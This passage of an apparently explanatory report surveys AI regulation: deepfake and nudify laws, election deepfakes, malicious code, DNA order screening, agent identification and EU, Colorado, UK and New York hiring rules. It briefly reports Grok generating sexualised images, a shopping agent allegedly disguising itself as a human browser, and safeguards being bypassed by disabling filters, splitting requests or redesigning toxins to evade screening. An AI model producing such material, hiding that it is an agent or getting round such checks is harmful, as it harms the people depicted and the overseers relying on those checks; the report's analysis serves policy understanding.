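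The government has also seized websites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) covered an operation in June. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), the campaign group NCOSE welcomed the first seizures of web domains under the Act. In October an international operation took down two more sites that carried child sexual abuse material and intimate images published without consent (U.S. Department of Justice, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026). Seizing a site removes many images at once, but its users can move to another one.

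### The EU's bans on tools

From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

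These bans are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 without them. The Council and the Parliament each added such a ban to their negotiating positions the following spring, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok came between those dates. Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026.

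Grok is a general-purpose product, so a ban on dedicated nudify apps would not have covered it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, therefore bans providers from supplying any system whose intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material. It also bans them from supplying a general image generator that meets two conditions. The generator's design, training or features must make the forbidden material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. It must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct observed or reported misuse.

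Almost any strong image generator could produce such pictures if nothing stopped it, so most cases will depend on the safeguards. Examples in the regulation's preamble include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. In *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss advised makers of image, video and audio models to prioritize these measures.

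The law is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 abusive requests and users make a million of them, a thousand abusive images still get through. The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the preamble sets a looser standard of state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Courts use preambles to interpret EU law, so the thousand images alone probably wouldn't make the generator illegal, but ignoring reports about them could.

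Openly published models are harder to judge. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, could switch off its safety filter with a change to the code too small to count as a significant technical modification. A developer can't recall copies of a model after publishing it. The preamble allows for this by making corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system. Cleaning the training data before release is the safeguard most likely to last, though users can still retrain a model on their own pictures.

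Anyone who tests whether an AI system makes child abuse images may commit a crime if it does, a problem that does not arise when an authority checks for a hidden watermark by generating a landscape. The EU ban leaves room for national defences covering people who handle such material with legal authority. In November 2025, the British government proposed authorising selected organisations to test whether systems make these images.

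The ban on using such systems is narrower. It covers only deployers who intend to make the forbidden material, so accidental results don't count. People who use a system for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so the ban appears not to cover a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home. National criminal law has to cover that case. A 2024 directive requires EU countries to make sharing such fakes without consent a crime by June 2027.

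The ban also has a gap, because it covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity but excludes realistic pictures of partly dressed people. This is surprising, since Grok's image generation prompted the law and much of the material its users requested showed women in bikinis. The table applies the American and European rules to some typical cases.

| Case | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU bans on tools |
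|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude fake of a real adult, posted without consent | Crime if the other conditions hold; removal on request | Tool illegal if built for this or without adequate safeguards |
| The same picture, never shared | Not covered | Same as above |
| Realistic nude of an invented adult | Not covered | Not covered |
| Realistic sexual image of an invented child | Not covered; obscenity law may apply | Tool illegal if built for this or without adequate safeguards |
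| Real adult edited into a bikini | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cartoonish nude of a real adult | No crime; removal duty may apply | Not covered |

EU and US law differ most on sexual images of children who do not exist. EU law treats realistic images of this kind as child sexual abuse material. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers possessing such images at home, Cole reported. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing them.

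### Minnesota's ban and the First Amendment

The US state of Minnesota has tried to ban tools that create fake intimate images. Its law, HF 1606, took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an intimate body part that the original photograph of an identifiable person did not show, according to the Reuters report *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law* (MPR News, 2026). The law covers a general image generator if users can make such images with it. The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation.

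xAI sued. Its complaint, which MPR News quoted, conceded that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. The company objected that the law also covers satire, and illustrated the point with pictures of President Trump in scant clothing.

HF 1606 faces a legal difficulty because it restricts speech based on its content. American courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compared HF 1606 with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's Supreme Court upheld that law in 2020 because it punished only intentional sharing without consent and exempted journalism, medicine and science. Masnick, a persistent critic of internet regulation,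 considers the new law far too broad.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that xAI was attacking the whole law before anyone had enforced it. It argued that the company would have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones, and that xAI had effectively conceded that many are constitutional.

No court has yet settled the argument. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to the case summary in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (AI Challenge Watch). On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so there is little indication of how the court views the free speech question.

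xAI changed Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect and before the September ruling, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). The company says Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections", and it has begun suing users it accuses of getting around them.

### Election deepfakes

A viewer can usually tell whether a picture shows a naked body, but it is much harder to judge whether a video is deceptive enough to harm a candidate, which is the test some states use.

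California's 2024 law AB 2839 banned people from maliciously distributing materially deceptive media about candidates and elections, starting 120 days before a vote. It allowed parody only with a label in text as large as any other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody campaign advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024, finding among other things that the label would fill the screen in a video like Kohls's. In August 2025 he struck the law down. That month he also rejected a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

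Hawaii's 2024 law covered deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged it, and a federal court struck it down in January 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the courts in both states reasoned that laws this broad could deter people from making parody and satire.

Better drafting alone wouldn't fix the problem, because laws like these require an official to decide what a video implies about a politician, whether that is false, and how voters might react. The same clip could be an obvious joke on a comedy channel but fool people in a family group chat. Courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and they don't want officials making these judgments during a campaign. A ban on fake recordings that give the wrong polling date would be easier to defend, because anyone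 can look up the date.

Minnesota's 2023 election deepfake law remains in force, but the courts haven't endorsed its definition. A state legislator who challenged the law waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, and the appeals court counted the delay against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

### Malicious code

Malicious code does harm when it runs, and the victim may never see it. Lawmakers have mostly not written special rules for AI-generated code. They rely on computer misuse law, which punishes attacks, and increasingly on product security law, which requires sellers to make their software secure.

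The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, regardless of who or what wrote the program. In 2024 a Tokyo court applied Japan's existing law on computer viruses in the same way, convicting a man with little technical training who had used chatbots to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

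Banning the item itself is harder, because much malicious code does the same things as useful code. A program that encrypts every file in a folder and deletes the originals may be a security tool or ransomware, depending on whether the owner of the files agreed and who holds the key, and neither fact is in the code. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make or sell hacking tools, but only if the tool was designed primarily for crime and the maker or seller intends it for that use. Without those limits, the companies that test banks' defences would be breaking the law.

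Product security law addresses code that is careless rather than malicious. An AI coding assistant, for example, can leave a flaw that an attacker later exploits. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of products with digital elements, from smart locks to accounting software, must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supply security updates, generally for at least five years. These main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours.

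These duties apply whether a person or a model wrote the lock's software. A one-person business that sells an app made entirely with a chatbot is a manufacturer, even if the owner can't read the code. Regulators therefore don't have to determine which lines came from AI, which is often impossible once a programmer has edited them. Under EU law, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

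Product law applies only to products placed on the market. It therefore doesn't cover a script that a hospital technician gets from a chatbot and runs on the hospital's own server, or malware that a criminal writes for their own use. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is mostly exempt too.

Code also doesn't have to pass through any single checkpoint. App stores and antivirus programs inspect some of it, but a script can go straight from a chatbot to a victim's machine. The closest thing to a common checkpoint is the company whose AI generates the code, and several companies refuse requests for malware under their own policies. Refusals can't stop someone who splits the work into innocent-looking parts or runs an open model. This is one reason lawmakers have become interested in models' hacking ability, which developers can test before release.

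### Dangerous DNA

An AI model can also output a biological sequence, the string of letters that specifies a gene or a protein. The sequence is harmless as text. To turn it into a physical molecule, most laboratories send it to a company that manufactures DNA to order, so it can be checked at that stage.

When a customer submits an order, the company's screening software cuts the sequence into short stretches, compares them with databases of genes from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and usually also compares the proteins they would produce. If a stretch matches, a specialist looks at what the gene does and asks who the customer is and why they need it. A university laboratory with approval to study the pathogen may get its order. Otherwise the company can refuse and alert the authorities.

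False alarms come mainly from biological similarity rather than chance. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of 50 has 4^50 (about 10^30) possible spellings, and two unrelated stretches will practically never match. But a dangerous bacterium shares many of its everyday genes with harmless relatives, and software that flagged all of them would overwhelm the specialists with innocent orders. Many systems therefore check whether the closest match is a dangerous organism or a harmless one.

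This method looks for resemblance, but a protein's danger comes from what it does, and AI has exposed that weakness. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used protein design models to change the sequences of known toxins while trying to preserve their function. They reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening tools missed many of the altered versions. After the tools' makers issued a patch, the tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the toxins, so the number of working designs is unknown.

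Screening has been mostly voluntary. The largest manufacturers formed a consortium in 2009 whose members agree to check orders and customers, but firms outside it can compete by avoiding the cost of screening. A 2024 White House framework would have required scientists with federal grants to buy from companies that screened. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in its Biotech Act of December 2025, and a US Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make screening compulsory. Neither was law in early 2026, and customers refused by one company could still try another.

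Criminal law already covers a few finished biological products. American law bans unauthorised production of the smallpox virus, including any derivative with more than 85% of the gene sequence of the virus's deadlier form. That law punishes people after they have made the virus, whereas screening can stop them from making it.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen it before it exists, because few people own the specialised machines and chemicals needed to produce it. The order contains much of the evidence the company needs. Fake intimate images reach platforms only after someone has made them, and usually after others have seen them, while malicious code needs no manufacturer. Screening DNA orders may become less effective as laboratories buy benchtop machines that print DNA on site. The makers of those machines would then have to build screening into them, much as image generators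 build in watermarks. Some lawmakers have also tried to regulate the AI models, by setting a lower compute threshold for those trained on biological data.

### When the output is an action

AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking flights, moving money or changing files, so their most important output may be an action. An agent that deletes the wrong customer database leaves nothing for a platform to remove or a detector to scan, and the EU's marking duty doesn't cover actions.

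*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan of the AI governance think tank GovAI and colleagues, proposes labelling the activity instead, with identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction and which agent it is. A bank that receives a payment request, for example, would learn that software sent it and could trace who deployed the software. The paper also recommends monitoring agents in real time and keeping logs of what they do. Logs can reveal a harmful pattern that no single action shows, such as an agent making 4,000 transfers just below the limit for review.

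OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, already signs its requests to websites cryptographically, so a site can verify where they came from. Agents without such a label are harder to identify because they can look like a person using an ordinary browser. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself in this way. Amazon based its suit partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also covers malicious code.

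If a website refused every visitor that had neither an agent's label nor proof of being human, ordinary people would have to identify themselves to read the news. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures threaten privacy and could concentrate power in the companies that run them. They also recognise that people can run agents on their own computers, with no provider to attach a label or keep a log.

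When an agent's action goes through an outside service, that service is therefore the most dependable place to check it. A bank, for example, can require a second confirmation for any large transfer, and this works equally well against an agent that hides that it is an AI. No outside service is involved when an agent damages files on its owner's own computer.

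## How a use is classified as high-risk

Sector-based rules deal with harm that comes from what somebody does with an AI system's output. For example, if software scores a job applicant 64 out of 100 and the employer interviews only people above 70, the applicant loses her chance at the job. The score is harmless as an output, and none of the labelling laws or bans on harmful material would apply to it.

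The most detailed rule of this kind is Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, which defines high-risk AI systems. Companies may sell and use these systems, but the provider has to manage their risks, check the data behind them, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the system. Only systems in the high-risk category have these compliance costs. An estimate that supported the Commission's 2021 proposal put them at €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product of a company with 50 employees, according to *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe.

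Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. Providers classify their own systems, and national authorities can check the result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the fullest guidance and contains dozens of worked examples, but it is not binding.

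According to the Commission, having a person approve the result, such as a recruiter signing off a ranking, does not change the software's intended purpose, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. The software must also be AI as the Act defines it, which roughly means that it infers from its input how to produce an output. A spreadsheet that adds ten points for every exam pass, using a formula that someone typed in, generally doesn't meet this definition, even if an employer relies on it just as heavily.

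### Regulated products

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws, for example on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that looks for tumours on X-rays is itself a medical device and usually needs such an assessment. AI that stops lift doors closing on a passenger is a safety component.

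AI that shortens the wait for a lift by learning when the building is busy is not a safety component. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 made this clearer. Under the amended definition, the provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the definition excludes systems that only improve convenience, efficiency or performance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. The waiting-time software would count if a fault in it could send the lift off with its doors open.

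The Act's main high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to industrial machines, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas, the European Parliament had wanted to do the same for every product law in the annex.

### The listed uses

Annex III covers systems that are not part of a regulated product. It lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. South Korea's AI law has a comparable list of "high-impact" uses.

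Only specific uses within each of these areas count as high-risk. Software that sets the price of life or health insurance for individuals is on the list, but software that prices car insurance is not. The European Commission would not treat an accounting firm's AI system as law enforcement if the firm uses it to meet a legal duty to look for money laundering, because the firm is acting for itself and not for the police.

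Scoring a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, while scoring a company's is not, and the draft guidelines are still confusing about sole traders. They count sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings, but in an example about the owner of a business that is not a separate legal entity, the Commission concludes that software using only business data does not evaluate a natural person. A lender that serves self-employed plumbers could therefore find support for either view of whether its credit scoring is a listed use.

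### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A provider whose system performs a listed use can still escape the high-risk category if the system meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. Checking whether a teacher's marks are inconsistent is an example.
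- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions for an official.

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt from high-risk classification, and the provider doesn't have to show separately that the risk is small. All four conditions cover software that typically does not materially influence the decision. The Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

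The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but drawing a conclusion about their likely behaviour is. The rule can apply even when the people profiled aren't the ones the software is supposed to assess. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from company policy, which would normally meet the third condition for the exception. But the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and stays high-risk.

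A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but lawmakers kept it in a simpler form, as Cooley explains.

### Three hiring tools

Suppose a retailer buys three AI tools to handle 400 applications for one job. One ranks the applicants, another converts their CVs to a standard layout and stores them in a searchable database, and the third arranges interviews. Annex I does not apply because none of the tools is part of a regulated product, but all three are used in recruitment, which Annex III lists.

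The ranking tool is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, reading their CVs and showing the recruiter the best 20. Its task is neither procedural nor preparatory, because the ranking is itself an assessment, and no person has finished any work that the tool could improve or check. Even if one of the conditions did apply, the tool would still be high-risk, because predicting people's suitability from their CVs is profiling. The recruiter can overrule the ranking, but may never open the other 380 applications.

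The European Commission considers the CV tool exempt because it organises information without assessing anybody. The draft describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks. Either condition would exempt the tool, but the error is unhelpful because providers have to record which condition they rely on. The tool would lose its exemption if the provider added a percentage showing how well each CV matched the job.

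The exemption depends on the tool's purpose, not its error rate. If the software misfiled the work experience of 3% of the 400 applicants, a search for people who had worked in shops would miss 12 of them, even though nobody had ranked them.

The scheduling tool compares calendars, proposes times and sends reminders. The Commission treats it as a narrow procedural task even when it records requests for a sign-language interpreter, because it does not help choose candidates.

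| Question | Ranks applicants | Reformats CVs | Schedules interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a regulated product? | No | No | No |
| Listed use? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Exception available? | No | Yes, narrow or preparatory task | Yes, narrow procedural task |
| Profiling? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | High-risk | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |

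These answers assume that the tools are separate. If one company sells them as a package and the ranking tool works from the reformatted CVs, the Commission would treat the combination as a single system, and the CV tool would probably lose its exemption. The scheduler would be more likely to keep its exemption, because it runs only after the recruiter has picked the interviewees.

Classification also depends on who controls the tool. Software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies for herself falls outside Annex III, but an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. Similarly, a tool that writes a job description from the recruiter's own list of qualifications is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications is not. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the exceptions offer employers limited relief, which seems right for any tool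 that evaluates candidates.

### How much the rules cover

The study *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tested the draft rules on 106 AI systems. It classified 18% as high-risk, compared with the 5% to 15% that the Commission had estimated in 2021, and 42% as low-risk. The classification of the remaining 40% was unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement.

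Those figures are a poor guide to the current law. The researchers worked from drafts and did not consider the Article 6(3) exceptions, and most of the systems came from industry, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges. The exceptions would probably have moved some systems out of the high-risk group.

The institute's later study covered 628 German AI start-ups. A language model classified their products from public descriptions, and lawyers and other reviewers checked the results. Of the 559 start-ups they could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. The institute concluded that the Commission's figure does not hold for German start-ups.

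That conclusion is premature, because the two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute classified each company by its riskiest application. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 uses of AI, almost four each. If each of the 142 companies had a single high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be closer to 25%. Start-ups are also a poor guide to AI as a whole, since many sell to hospitals and personnel departments, where high-risk uses are common.

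The draft guidelines have resolved, at least provisionally, some of the cases that appliedAI could not classify in 2023. All three difficult areas now have worked examples, so a company with an interview scheduler can look up how it is classified. But the EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), a May newsletter, said final guidelines were due by the end of the year, and the text was apparently still a draft in early December.

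Better guidelines won't settle every case, because whether a tool "materially influences" a decision depends on how people use it, and the provider has to judge that before anyone has used it. The institute could not classify 69 of its start-ups, partly because the answer depended on technical details or customers' circumstances that public descriptions didn't include. The share of high-risk start-ups would rise to 34% if all 69 were high-risk and fall to 23% if none were.

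### Why the duties start late

High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, so no high-risk duties apply to the three hiring tools yet.

The main reason was a shortage of technical standards. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, without giving a number or a method of measurement. Official European standards are supposed to fill in such details, and authorities presume that a company that follows them complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard,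 on quality management, and were still preparing the others.

The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines, and published a draft only eleven weeks before the duties would have applied. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. More than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They had an obvious interest in delay, but they were right that nobody could yet tell them how to comply.

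The delay shows that writing the list was easier than applying it. To regulate "recruitment or selection", for example, someone has to decide how to test a ranking tool for bias, who may certify it and which national office will take complaints. Similar decisions are needed across eight areas and a long list of product laws, and the EU set the start date before doing most of this work.

The Commission proposed tying the new start date to the standards, with a final deadline in case the standards never came, but the Council and the Parliament both preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, though they may have to comply without standards if drafting is delayed again.

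The postponement also lets a provider that puts a ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027 keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Only systems for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same, by August 2030. Software changes often, so many tools will lose this exemption, but a provider with a finished product has a good reason to launch early and change little.

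### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado's 2024 law, the first broad state law on high-risk AI in the United States, classified a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A substantial factor was an AI output that helped to make such a decision and could alter the result.

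The retailer's ranking tool would clearly have met this test. The CV tool and the scheduler would probably have been exempt, since the law had its own exception for narrow procedural tasks. Colorado's law differed more from the EU's on general-purpose tools. Its test was based on what a system did in use, so a general chatbot could have become high-risk when an employer relied on it to choose between applicants, whatever its developer had intended.

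The law never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature failed to agree on amendments in its regular 2025 session and met again that August to move the date to 30 June 2026. In spring 2026 xAI challenged the law, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's Attorney General had also said he would not enforce it that summer while legislators worked on a replacement (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

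On 14 May 2026 the governor signed that replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the term "high-risk" and applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), it covers tools that process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions and recommendations, and consequential decisions still include those on jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services.

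Colorado's amendments changed the law's duties far more than the test for which uses it covers. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the legislature removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also removed compulsory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. The remaining duties mostly concern transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. An employer that uses a tool to rank applicants in Colorado will have to be open about it, but this law won't require the employer to guard against bias in advance. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and Holland & Knight (2026) noted that companies can no longer use contracts to shift liability for their own discriminatory use of such tools.

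Technology companies had warned that the 2024 duties would drive businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The legislature kept the list of consequential decisions, so Colorado's retreat is weak evidence against using one. It does show that a list covering ordinary employers and landlords creates many opponents, who will focus on what the law would cost them.

### Britain's existing regulators

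The United Kingdom has no list of high-risk uses. In a 2023 white paper the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. For instance, the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in lending, and the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

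A British company doesn't need to find out whether its AI is high-risk, because nothing depends on the answer. It has to work out how older laws apply. The retailer's ranking tool must not discriminate, under the Equality Act 2010, and must handle applicants' data lawfully. Those laws have no exemption for narrow tasks, so a CV tool that misfiled people's work experience could be in breach of the duty to keep personal data accurate. (The EU has a similar data protection law, which applies to exempt systems as well.)

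Existing regulators can act without waiting for new standards. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from details such as their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations.

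The weakness is that regulators' responsibilities leave gaps. Britain has no single regulator for recruitment software. One body looks at personal data and another at discrimination, but neither has the job of checking that a ranking tool can tell a good applicant from a bad one. A tool that ranked people almost at random, without favouring any group, might satisfy both bodies while denying capable applicants interviews. Under the AI Act, its provider would have to show that it was accurate enough for its purpose.

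### The case for lists and the case against

People who favour lists of uses argue that they let regulators match duties to the harm each use could cause. A hiring tool needs tests that compare how often it selects men and women, while software that controls a gas network needs tests of what happens when a sensor fails. A rule about AI in general cannot require either test. Regulators who know the field can also tell a serious fault from a trivial one, as the bodies that assess medical devices already do.

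The EU gets only part of this benefit. It classifies AI as high-risk by its use, but then applies the same general duties to AI in hiring and in gas networks. The details specific to each use are left to standards that are still missing. Laws about one sector can be more precise. New York City's law covers only AI in hiring and promotion, and it specifies the calculations for its bias audits, although few employers have published an audit.

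Lists are also easy to check, at least at first. The maker of a video game can quickly see that its software is in none of the eight areas of Annex III. The exceptions in Article 6(3), which lawmakers added to spare harmless systems, are harder to apply. A provider has to argue that its system doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work, and that takes a lawyer.

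Critics object that a list covers only the uses lawmakers knew about when they wrote it. The European Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as for the uses already listed. Adding a new area requires amending the Act. EU lawmakers can move quickly when a scandal forces them to, as they did with the ban on nudify tools, but by then people had already been harmed.

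Annex III does not list companionship as a use, although a companion chatbot's replies could seriously harm a lonely or ill person who talks to it every night. A chatbot that judged the user's mood from her voice would count as an emotion recognition system, which Annex III lists under biometrics. One that made the same judgement from her typed messages would not, because the Commission does not regard the content of typed text as biometric data.

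The other objection concerns general-purpose tools, which have no single sector. A chatbot can rank job applicants, mark essays and advise on asylum claims. In the Commission's view, a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, has made those uses part of its intended purpose, so the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. This closes much of the loophole in the Council's 2022 position, but, oddly, two chatbots built on the same model can fall into different categories because one company described its product more carefully.

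Where a provider really has excluded hiring from a chatbot's permitted uses, responsibility can move to the customer. If the retailer's manager pasted 400 CVs into it and asked for the best 20, the retailer would arguably have changed the system's purpose and become its provider under the Act. The retailer would then have to meet all the high-risk duties, including writing technical documentation for software that it didn't build and can't inspect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a customer becomes the provider.

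## How sector rules are avoided and enforced

A company can avoid a sector-based rule without changing its software. An employer can say that its recruiters make the decisions and the software only helps them. The maker of a chatbot can say that its product is not for medical use. Someone, usually outside the company, then has to check whether the claim is true, and New York City's experience suggests that checking is hard.

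### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, an employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

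The core of the audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group's candidates who advance divided by the share for the most successful group. The auditor calculates it for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

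The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces it, defines those words narrowly. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the definition, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people drew from other evidence.

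These are all facts about the employer's internal process. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use the same model and only one will be covered, depending on how each describes its decisions.

An employer can give software a low enough weight to avoid the law without reducing its influence much. Suppose a retailer scores 400 applicants on three criteria. The software's rating of the CV counts for 30% of the total, and a manager's ratings of the cover letter and a short phone call count for 35% each. The law doesn't apply because the software has the smallest weight. But the manager's ratings on each criterion have a standard deviation of only 5 points, while the software's have a standard deviation of 20. If the three ratings are unrelated, the software contributes (0.30 × 20)² = 36 to the variance of the total score and the manager contributes 2 × (0.35 × 5)², or about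 6. The software therefore accounts for about 85% of the variance in total scores.

Nominal human review is an even simpler way to avoid the rules. A recruiter who confirms the software's 380 rejections in an hour spends less than ten seconds on each. The employer can say that it doesn't rely on the software alone, because she looked at the CVs too. The software also hasn't overruled anyone, because she agreed with it every time.

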